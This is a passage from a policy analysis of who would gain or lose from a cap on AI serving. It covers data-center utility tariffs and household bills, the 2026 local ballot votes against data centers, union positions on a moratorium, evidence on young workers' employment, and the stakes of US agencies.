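Customers pay more for the $1 billion plant than the $50 million a year that goes to shareholders. If the utility borrows at 5% and spreads the cost of the plant over 40 years, it also needs $25 million a year for interest and $25 million to pay off the plant, for a total of $100 million a year before taxes and running costs. Suppose the utility built the plant for one data center and a cap then keeps the data center from opening. Regulators could make shareholders absorb the cost, but a utility that built with the regulators' approval has a strong claim to recover its money. Regulators could instead spread the cost over everyone else, so that a million other customers would each pay $100 a year. Or the utility could hold the data center to a contract that requires payment whether or not it uses the power.

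AEP Ohio has used contracts of this last kind since July 2025. A special tariff, meaning a published set of prices and conditions, requires them for new data centers above 25 megawatts (MW). The law firm Vorys summarizes the main terms in *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*. Data centers must pay for up to 85% of the capacity they reserve, compared with 65% under the earlier rules. Those without strong credit and plenty of cash must post collateral. A developer that cancels, or delays by more than a year, must reimburse all of the utility's construction costs.

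Applied to the $100 million plant, the two minimums would divide the annual cost like this if the data center used no power at all:

| Contract | Data center pays | Left for others | Per customer, if a million share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | $0 | $100 million | $100 |
| 65% minimum | $65 million | $35 million | $35 |
| 85% minimum | $85 million | $15 million | $15 |

If the cap cut the data center's use by a fifth instead of stopping it, the data center would still pay for 85%. Leaving the contract early doesn't help much either. The shortest contract gives the data center up to four years to reach full size, then runs for eight more. The data center can leave only after the fifth of those eight years, and it then owes three years of minimum charges, the same amount it would have paid by staying.

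The tariff would protect other customers fairly well against a moderate cap, but less well against a severe one. After twelve years, customers would have paid off only $300 million of the $1 billion plant, and someone would still owe the other $700 million. The tariff also exempted data centers that already had contracts, although they could lose this exemption, according to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* page. By February 2026, AEP Ohio had signed data center agreements for nearly 18 GW, of which only 5.6 GW came under the new terms, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

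A cap would also affect every data center at once. Normally, if one customer fails, another may want its capacity, and the tariff lets customers ask AEP Ohio to reassign up to a quarter of theirs. Under a cap, there might be no one to take it. Ohio's regulators had this sort of danger in mind when they found "data center industry-wide risks" that other customers don't pose, in an order quoted by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. The contracts would determine whether a company could refuse to pay because a new law forbids it to run its chips, and billions of dollars might be at stake.

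AEP Ohio's tariff showed how much of the planned demand was real. The utility once had requests for more than 30 GW, about three times New York City's peak demand. Developers of only about 13 GW were willing to pay for an engineering study, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), and they eventually signed for 5.6 GW. Estimates that count every announced project as a loss under a cap therefore probably overstate the loss.

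The fight over the tariff also suggests how groups might divide over a cap's implementing law. Ohio's utilities commission lists the parties to two rival settlements (PUCO, 2025). Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Google signed one, along with an energy group of the state's manufacturers. AEP Ohio signed the other, which the commission adopted, with the state's consumer advocate, Walmart and a group that works for affordable energy. On this tariff, then, household advocates sided with the utility rather than the cloud companies. The manufacturers' lobby still objects. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) points out that the minimum payments raise AEP's revenue, and the association's expert witness testified that the tariff could cost customers several billion dollars.

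### What data centers do to household bills

Data centers can lower other customers' bills as well as raise them. Wires and plants cost about the same however much power flows through them, so a utility with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales. A utility with $100 million in fixed costs and sales of 1 million megawatt-hours has to recover $100 per megawatt-hour to cover those costs. If data centers increase sales by a quarter without adding to fixed costs, that amount falls to $80.

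In *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, Wiser and colleagues (2025) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that data centers there were paying their full share of costs at the time, but it expected their growth to add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040. Growth costs more to serve when it needs new plants than when it fits within the existing system.

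The largest US electricity market, PJM, has run out of spare capacity. It serves about 66 million people in a region that includes most of Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia. PJM holds capacity auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year, and every plant selected gets the price bid by the most expensive one needed. Suppose customers need 100 units and the highest bid needed is $1 per unit, for a total of $100. If data centers add 5 units and that bid rises to $1.60, the original customers pay $160, which is $60 more than before, while the data centers pay $8. AEP Ohio's tariff can't prevent this because it covers the cost of wires, not the price of capacity.

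PJM's independent market monitor attributes to data centers $6.3 billion of the charges in the July 2026 capacity auction and nearly half of the $63.6 billion in the last four auctions, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). The $6.3 billion is about $95 per resident, though businesses will pay much of it. PJM's total wholesale costs rose 46%, to $56.7 billion, in the part of 2026 covered by *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026). Data centers' 9% share is about $5 billion, compared with a total increase of about $18 billion. If the monitor's figure captures data centers' full effect on prices, most of the increase had other causes.

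Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Full of Cold Air* that bills in the region have risen by about 20% mainly because of how PJM itself designs its auctions and models supply and demand. They reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research to the AI and energy industries. Rising demand and auction design can both contribute to higher bills, because a badly designed auction can turn a moderate increase in demand into a very large increase in price. Either less demand or a better auction would help.

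A cap on AI serving would not lower bills in PJM quickly. The July auction, which set capacity prices for the year beginning in June 2028, hit its price limit and still bought too little capacity, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*. So slightly lower demand would shrink the shortage without lowering the price. Over a decade the savings could be much larger, because PJM expects data center demand to grow by as much as 70 GW by 2038. But PJM wants to hold a special auction to get new plants built for that demand. Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, reports that the plan's success depends on states shielding ordinary customers from the cost. If a cap took effect after developers had built those plants, the region would have too much capacity and too few customers to pay for it.

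A cap would probably help households if it were adopted before the next wave of construction, but could hurt them if adopted afterward. Consumer advocates therefore have a reason to support an early cap, but only if its implementing law keeps utilities from charging households for unused equipment.

### Regions that tax data centers and regions that exempt them

Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest concentration of data centers and depends on them more than almost any other place. JLARC found that data centers provided 31% of Loudoun's local revenue, the highest share among the five Virginia localities with established data center industries. The money pays for schools and has let the county keep its tax on homes lower than it would otherwise be.

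Much of this revenue comes from a tax on the computers, which lose taxable value quickly. Suppose a county values servers at 50% of their purchase price in the first year and 10% in the fifth, and charges $4 for every $100 of value. Servers that cost $1 billion would bring in $20 million in the first year but only $4 million in the fifth. A freeze on new chips would cut this revenue by four-fifths in four years, even if every existing machine kept running. If the treaty let owners replace old chips with new ones, the county would lose only the growth it hoped for. Loudoun's representatives would therefore care a great deal about whether the treaty allows replacements, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does.

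Texas gives up sales tax revenue to attract data centers. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, projects that the exemption will cost the state $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). At the state's 6.25% rate, that implies about $53 billion in purchases. But a cap would not recover the $3.3 billion, because the state can't tax servers that nobody buys. Texas would gain revenue only where it could end the exemption and still attract data centers. Virginia has a similar exemption, so the state forgoes revenue from the same data centers that fund Loudoun County's budget. Members of one state's delegation in Congress could disagree about a cap for this reason alone.

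Data centers create far more jobs in construction than in operation. JLARC found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building needs about 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction and about 50 once it opens, half of them contractors. Most of the construction jobs last only while developers keep starting new buildings, so a freeze would end them within a year or two. This matters most to construction unions. A town that already has its data center would lose few jobs.

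States that expect data centers would have different losses from states that already have them. In September 2026, Pennsylvania had 32.2 GW of proposed capacity and only 1.5 GW in operation, while Texas had 30.2 GW of proposals and Virginia 24.9 GW, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures in *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026). If the government gave out permits according to past use, Virginia's existing sites would get a large share and Pennsylvania's almost nothing. Pennsylvania's officials might then fight for an auction, which would at least let new sites bid. But a governor whose voters don't want the new sites may not fight hard.

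### The November 2026 ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers and sided against data centers in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a review for the election site Ballotpedia, sorts the measures by type.

| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
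| Approved partial bans, such as bans on large sites | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Required a public vote on certain large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Required financial guarantees from developers that seek tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
| Rejected non-binding statements of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
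| Rejected rezoning for data centers | 4 | Ohio |
| Refused to add data centers to a site's approved uses | 1 | Nevada |
| Rejected terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio |
| Rejected stricter reviews of large projects | 1 | North Dakota |

Nine of the 40 had no legal force, and several others only added a step to the approval process. But 17 were full or partial bans, and the margins were often large. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of all voters in these contests sided against data centers. The Highland County Press reports in *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* that about 80% of voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected each of four rezonings, and more than 87% in the village of Perry voted for the financial guarantees. Piqua, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center,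 voted two to one to ban data centers. Its voters also removed the mayor and two other city commissioners who had approved the project.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected stricter reviews by 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, explains that the reviews would also have applied to other large projects and would not have affected the data center the city had already approved. The mayor opposed the reviews as too expensive for a small city. The vote is therefore weak evidence that Harwood's residents like data centers.

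The reasons people gave were mostly local. Activists cited electricity costs, pollution, water, noise and the loss of farmland. Mahoney quotes an organizer in northern Florida who knocked on doors that fall and found that utility bills and data centers came up "almost every time". Nationally, half of the 10,548 adults Pew surveyed that summer thought data centers were mostly bad for household energy costs, and 54% thought they were mostly bad for the environment. Gibbs (2026), in *Map shows states welcoming data centers, and those pushing back*, adds that 60% would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area, including 54% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats, counting people who lean toward each party.

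The 77% is probably higher than a national vote would produce, because citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot, and people are most likely to start a petition where they are already angry about a project. Voters also favored limits in all six local votes held in 2026 before November, including one in Monterey Park, California, where a ban passed by 86% to 14%, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

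### From town bans to state moratoriums

States have begun to follow the towns. New York adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centers in July 2026, which *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) describes as alarming to the industry. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator in September to stop issuing data center permits. According to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026), Abbott then lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned on a longer halt.

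The new governors of Ohio, Georgia, Michigan and New Mexico made similar promises. Stock and Thornton (2026) calculate in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* that states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction have about 40% of the country's planned capacity. The Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, fell 6.4% on the Thursday after the election, which Stock and Thornton attribute to fears of tighter regulation.

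Before the election, legislators had become less inclined to offer data centers incentives. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 32% of an older set of data center bills would have introduced or increased incentives, but only 11% of a newer set would have. In Georgia, where electricity bills had become an election issue, Democrats won control of the state's utility commission for the first time in decades. That commission would help decide who pays for unused power plants if a cap took effect.

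But promises are easier to obtain than moratoriums. Opponents of data centers in Ohio want a constitutional amendment in 2027 that would ban sites using more than 25 MW. They will need more signatures than they expected because the requirement depends on turnout in the last election for governor, which set a record (Kasler, 2026, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*). Meanwhile, in early December, Congress sent the president a bill that would make data centers easier to supply with electricity by speeding up federal approval of power lines and other energy projects.

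### Would these voters support a cap on use?

None of the 41 measures required voters to use less AI. A resident of Piqua can vote to keep Meta out and still use the same chatbot at the same price, because the company can run it elsewhere. The ban spares residents the local burdens of a data center and leaves them nearly all of the benefit. A serving cap, by contrast, would affect the chatbot wherever it ran. The votes are therefore good evidence that people don't want data centers near their homes, but weak evidence that they would give up any AI service to have fewer of them.

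A cap might not give these voters what they want, because developers would still choose where to use their permits. They could close an old site in Virginia and move its permits to a new one in Ohio. A moratorium gives a town much more certainty without limiting its residents' use of AI, so supporters of the federal moratorium bill can't assume that their voters would accept a cap.

The campaigns do offer organization to supporters of a cap. Unlike the scattered members of Olson's large groups, a household beside a planned data center has a lot at stake, and so do its neighbors. Conserve Ohio, a campaign group with members from both parties, helped towns draft their measures, and nine communities passed versions of its proposed state ban. Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums before the election (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). These groups have volunteers,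 lawyers, and local officials who owe them their seats, none of whom the campaign for AI safety could easily recruit from scratch.

The industry can try to buy off some of this opposition, but has so far offered little. Five data center companies agreed in 2026 to put $8.4 million toward helping AEP Ohio's customers with their bills. That is enough for about 21,000 people (Shillcock 2026, *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit*), out of roughly 1.5 million customers. Supporters of a cap could offer more by guaranteeing in the implementing law that no new site gets permits without local consent and that households never pay for power plants built for data centers that don't open. Utilities would resist the second guarantee, since their shareholders might have to pay instead.

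## Which workers would gain or lose?

A serving cap would make AI more expensive, which would help some of the workers who compete with it and hurt those who use it to produce more. A young programmer may be in both groups, competing with coding agents and also depending on them. Construction workers would lose jobs if the cap led companies to stop building data centers. They have strong unions and know what they would lose, so legislators are likely to hear from them first.

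### When a higher price saves a job

A cap protects a job only if AI had been doing the work for nearly as much as a person would cost. If a cap raises the price of AI by 56%, as in the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, an insurer that could pay a clerk $30 to process a claim would save money by switching from AI to the clerk only if AI had cost more than about $19 per claim before the cap.

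| AI's cost per claim before the cap | AI's cost under the cap | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.56 | AI, as before |
| $15 | $23.40 | AI, as before |
| $22 | $34.32 | The clerk, instead of AI |
| $35 | $54.60 | The clerk, as before |

The clerk gets work back only where AI used to cost between about $19 and $30 per claim. A tighter cap would widen that range. If a long freeze quadrupled the price, the range would start at $7.50.

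Many employers also pay someone to check what AI produces, and a cap doesn't raise that person's wage. If the $22 claim consists of $4 in tokens and $18 in checking, a 56% rise in the price of tokens adds $2.24, and the insurer stays with AI. The cap may also not protect the clerk for long. If AI prices kept falling at their recent pace, AI would undercut the clerk again on the $34.32 claim in about six weeks.

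For workers who produce more with AI, the loss depends on how heavily they use it. Suppose an employer spends $20 a day on tokens for a programmer and gets $120 of extra work. Under the cap, the tokens would cost $31.20, so the employer's gain would fall from $100 to about $89, which would change little. Another programmer directs a team of agents that costs $300 a day and produces $400 of extra work. Those agents would cost $468 under the cap, so the employer would cut back on them, and the programmer would lose whatever share of the gain had gone into pay.

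A freeze on new capacity would threaten construction workers, as it would chipmakers. Construction workers would still have plenty to build under a speed limit on individual AI systems, such as Aguirre's, or a cap that let computing power double every year. The few people who operate data centers would mostly keep their jobs under any of these limits.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million workers. The first version appeared in August 2025, and the current one extends to June 2026. The paper follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorts occupations into fifths by how susceptible their tasks are to language models.

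They found no widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

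Firms reduced their young staff mostly by hiring fewer people, and less through dismissals. Using data on what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly have it do tasks for them. In occupations where people mainly use it to support their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

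The study doesn't establish that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the divergence between more and less exposed occupations also began before ChatGPT. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes high rates a less likely explanation. It also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, which makes a slump in the technology industry a less likely explanation.

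*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found less sign of harm in the government's monthly household survey. The paper covers graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when many were looking for their first job. Their unemployment rate was not unusually high compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

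*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the same survey to look at hiring directly. It measures the share of young people without jobs who move into the most exposed fifth of occupations each month. That share started at 2.65% and rose by 0.03 percentage points relative to the share for workers aged 30 to 49. The standard error is 0.4 points, so the true change could be a fall of more than a quarter of the starting rate. The survey is too small to settle whether employers are hiring fewer young people into these jobs.

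*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported in October 2026 that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. But firms also ended fewer contracts, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. A graduate who can't find a programming job and takes one in a shop is missing from the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations, which probably makes the effect look bigger. Fairlie and Wu's comparison may make it look smaller, because if AI had already begun to hurt graduates in 2024 or 2025, their baseline includes part of the damage.

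The most likely explanation is that AI has made it harder for young people to enter some occupations, without yet causing much unemployment. A cap on AI serving would help them only in the narrow range of cases where AI costs nearly as much as employing them.

### Why the building trades oppose limits

Data centers account for only 2.3% of US construction spending, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), but they provide a large share of the work for some local unions. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reports union officials' estimates that data centers provide at least 40% of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio, and at least 50% for Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), around Washington, D.C. After recruiting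 no apprentices for four years, a boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania was assembling a class of more than 200 because of new power plants.

Non-union workers also do much of the data center construction. A contractors' association suggested to Levy that data center work is probably about one-third union, like other commercial construction. The plumbers and pipefitters' union says it has members on more than 90% of US data center projects. Both figures can be right, because union pipefitters may work beside non-union carpenters.

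The unions have fought restrictions to protect this stake. *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026) reports that union opposition helped sink bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania. In Maine, unions supported a bill to study possible restrictions until legislators added a temporary ban. Colorado state senator Cathy Kipp put tax incentives into a bill on clean energy for data centers to win labor's support, but the unions still opposed it and she withdrew it. Her bill would only have made building data centers more expensive, so a cap that stopped construction would probably meet stronger resistance.

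Construction unions sometimes accept conditions on data centers. A New Jersey bill that ties data centers' tax breaks to wage or labor standards moved quickly after a carpenters' union lobbied for it. North America's Building Trades Unions, an umbrella federation, praised a US Senate bill that sets worker protections for data center construction (NABTU 2026). These rules share out the work from new projects, which a construction union can accept more easily than fewer projects.

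In September 2026, five construction unions joined OpenAI, the investors Blackstone and SoftBank, and the data center operator QTS in a campaign group called the American Infrastructure Alliance. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the group wants to prevent moratoriums by agreeing on standards with officials in seven states, including Texas and Ohio. The unions are useful allies for the companies because they have members in nearly every congressional district, and no AI company can claim similar numbers in most of them. When Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey spoke in favor of a national moratorium, the plumbers' union president, Mark McManus (2026), wrote to complain and mentioned more than 1,000 members in Pallone's district and 12,000 in the state.

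McManus has also argued that if the union refused to build data centers, "the data centers would still be getting built". That is a fair reason for the union to take the work, but it doesn't apply to a law that would stop construction. The argument against such a law has to be about jobs.

The boom may do less for these unions than they expect. The organizer Stephen Lerner argues in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026) that unions made the same mistake when Washington built its subway in the 1970s and 1980s. Union members moved to that well-paid project, and non-union contractors took over the ordinary work they had left. He notes that 80% of construction workers belonged to unions at the end of the Second World War, compared with 11% now. Even if he is right, an apprentice who needs work this year has little reason to vote for a cap to prevent harm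 the union may suffer in ten years.

### Unions that limit automation directly

Other unions have gone after particular uses of AI or machines. Two contracts show what a union can get this way.

Hollywood's writers won rules on AI in their 2023 agreement after a strike that lasted almost five months. Studios may not count AI output as "literary material", so they can't cut a writer's pay or credit by treating the rewriting of an AI draft as lesser work. They can't require a writer to use AI software, and they must disclose when material they give a writer came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, and studios remain free to experiment with it themselves.

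The Writers Guild of America (WGA) kept all of these protections in a new contract that runs from May 2026 to May 2030, according to its *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. Screen Daily reports that the contract also adds requirements for studios that want to license scripts to generative AI systems. The WGA (2026) announced that 90% voted in favor of the contract, in a statement that also mentioned "industry contraction". The rules protect the pay and credit of writers who have work, but they can't make studios hire anyone.

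Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts walked out of 36 ports for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. The union's speeches opposed automation more broadly, but the contract bans only cranes that need no operator at all (Rojas, 2026, *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts*). Port operators can still bring in machines that do part of the work, as long as a person remains involved. The ban should hold until the contract expires in 2030, but each dockworker may handle more containers.

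A serving cap would be a clumsy substitute for the writers' or the dockworkers' contract. It would make a studio's AI drafts more expensive without protecting any writer's credit, and would hardly affect port cranes. The writers and dockworkers could get precise terms because they bargain with a small group of employers whose business they can stop. The dockworkers' union, the ILA, has only about 85,000 members, but ships and containers pile up within hours when they strike. A strike at a call center puts less pressure on the employer if AI can answer the phones.

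The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, have relied more on legislatures. Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026) reports that by May 2026 they and groups tied to the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had blocked bills favorable to driverless vehicles in at least eight states. The Teamsters want a human operator in every vehicle. They also want Congress to bar self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley agrees, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). The campaign shows that unions can win allies in both parties against automation. But a driverless truck carries much of its computing hardware on board, so the Teamsters would gain little from a cap that covered only data centers.

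National Nurses United's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) says that its members across the country have won contracts that bar hospitals from using AI to replace nurses' clinical judgment or make it less skilled. The union wants the same protection in state and federal law. Public employees are at an earlier stage. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution from AFSCME, the largest union of state and local government workers, demands that employers negotiate with unions over AI and calls for taxes on the AI industry to pay for retraining and other support.

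### Where unions stand on a moratorium

No union has had to take a position on a serving cap. The closest test is the moratorium bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, which would halt new AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards. Most of the positions below date from the spring and summer of 2026.

| Union or federation | Whom it represents | Position |
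|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Nurses | Endorses the bill |
| AAUP | University professors | Endorses the bill |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Flight attendants | President favors a slowdown; no formal endorsement |
| AFSCME | Public employees | Opposes subsidies for data centers; its resolution doesn't call for a moratorium |
| American Federation of Teachers | Teachers and other staff | Does not support a moratorium; defers to the AFL-CIO |
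| AFL-CIO | 65 unions with nearly 15 million workers | Wants data centers built with union labor, and rules on AI at work |
| NABTU | Building trades | Promotes data centers, with labor standards |
| IBEW | Electrical workers | Opposes bans; asked members to lobby Congress |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | Pipe trades | Opposes a national moratorium |

The AFL-CIO's position is a compromise among its members. At its convention in June 2026, delegates adopted a resolution that calls for union labor on data centers and for technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs. North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* also lists bargaining over new technology and protection for workers whom AI might replace. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the federation in Massachusetts, and others there made clear they did not support the moratorium, according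 to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

The compromise restrains unions whose members have little to gain from construction. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, stood beside Sanders when he called for a moratorium, but told reporters in May that the union was "deferring to the AFL-CIO within our big labor family". The AAUP, an affiliate of her union, endorsed the bill anyway. About half a dozen leaders of AFL-CIO unions joined Sanders at an event in April, but Bloomberg Law found that only the leaders of the nurses' and flight attendants' unions explicitly supported a slowdown.

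The building trades' opposition would probably carry over to any serving cap that stopped construction. The nurses' support might carry over too, because unlike many of the voters who rejected data centers in November, they object to AI in hospitals as well as to data centers. But a cap might leave most of the AI that nurses dislike in place, because hospitals are among the users that respond least to price. Nurses would do better with a law on staffing or clinical decisions. The AFL-CIO is already pressing states to stop AI from making health care decisions without human oversight, according to *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026).

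### Why the workers at risk are hard to organize

Far more people work in occupations exposed to AI than build data centers, but few of them belong to a union. About 11% of construction workers were union members in 2025, compared with 5.9% of other private sector workers, according to Bloomberg Law. Existing unions also can't easily represent people who have no job yet, and the clearest losses so far are among these people. A graduate whom an insurer would have hired in 2022 but wouldn't hire today has no workplace or colleagues, and often doesn't know that AI is the reason they weren't hired.

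A hypothetical example shows how workers' incentives differ. An electrician earns $100,000 a year, half of it from data centers. If a cap stopped construction and the electrician found no other work to replace it, the loss would be $50,000 a year. If the cap also raised a graduate's chance of getting a $60,000 entry-level office job by two percentage points, the graduate would gain an average of $1,200 a year. Forty such graduates together have almost as much at stake as the electrician, but the electrician has a union that can easily fill a council meeting.

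Many workers also think AI has helped them. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov survey 1,250 American workers in July and August 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. The 3% is only about 38 people, and workers may misjudge why they lost a job or got promoted. A survey of workers also misses many people who have never been hired. But workers' beliefs matter a lot politically, and a union that asked its members to support more expensive AI would have to persuade those who think AI got them promoted.

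This could change if employers began replacing experienced workers, who have colleagues, savings and sometimes a union, and who would know what they had lost. The Teamsters organized against driverless trucks before most drivers had lost anything, because drivers could see which machine was meant to replace them. An office worker who uses AI every day may not see it as a replacement until late, and may then prefer a ban on replacing staff to a cap on AI serving that makes the remaining work harder.

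## Which government agencies would gain or lose?

A serving cap would give some US government agencies new budgets and powers, and would restrict how others use AI. Agencies can influence ratification because senators ask agency officials whether the country can safely accept the limits and whether it could catch another country cheating. Doubts from the weapons laboratories hurt the nuclear test ban in the Senate. No agency has had to take a position on a serving cap, so the best evidence of where each would stand is what it has done about AI, or requested money to do, since 2025.

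The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials mainly seek larger budgets. James Q. Wilson thought in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that they often care more about autonomy, meaning freedom from outside interference in their work. Both motives matter here. A small testing office could multiply its budget by helping to enforce a cap. For the Pentagon, the extra money would be negligible, but inspections would reduce its autonomy.

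| Agency | What a cap could bring | What a cap could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | A chip register, permits and more model testing | Its role in promoting American AI |
| Energy Department | Verification work for its laboratories | Room to expand its own AI supercomputers |
| State Department | Negotiations and a lasting role in running the treaty | Some of its work with allies on AI supply chains |
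| Energy regulators | Perhaps a role in checking data centers' power use | Much of the growth they now oversee |
| Pentagon | Limits on rivals' AI | Freedom to use as much AI as it wants |
| Intelligence agencies | The job of detecting violations | Secrecy and computing power |
| Treasury | Revenue from permit auctions | Taxes on the profits of the AI boom |

### The agencies that could run a cap

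The Commerce Department already licenses exports of AI chips, so it could easily end up keeping the register. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how US export controls have spread from chips to chipmaking equipment and cloud services. In 2026 the administration went further and restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Two bills in Congress would give Commerce more of the powers it would need to enforce a cap. The Chip Security Act would require better tracking of advanced chips, which enforcers can't yet follow at scale. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let Commerce control foreigners' use of American chips through the cloud. Commerce could then restrict which customers companies serve, but not the total amount of serving. The bill is also meant to keep the United States ahead of China, whereas a cap would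 apply to American customers too.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wants to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 (NIST, 2026). The same White House request would cut NIST's overall budget by about 55%, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year just for the tasks that the administration's AI plan already gives it. A role in enforcing a treaty would give CAISI a strong argument for more money.

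But CAISI's mission also conflicts with a cap. It was the AI Safety Institute until 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name and a "pro-innovation" purpose. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists support for the "diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy" first among its aims. CAISI's officials would find it awkward to help make AI scarcer. Commerce might not get the work anyway, since Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a separate Department of Artificial Intelligence.

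The Energy Department has experience with verification. Its laboratories build sensors for detecting nuclear explosions and help train international nuclear inspectors, so they would be obvious candidates to develop ways of checking what chips are doing. They also use a lot of computing power. The president's fiscal 2027 budget request includes a new office for AI and quantum technology and $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories, according to the newsletter *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. At an average of about $170 million each, all seven would almost certainly be subject to inspection under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which covers any cluster worth more than about $500,000. The department would probably support a cap that came with funding for its verification work and exempted these machines.

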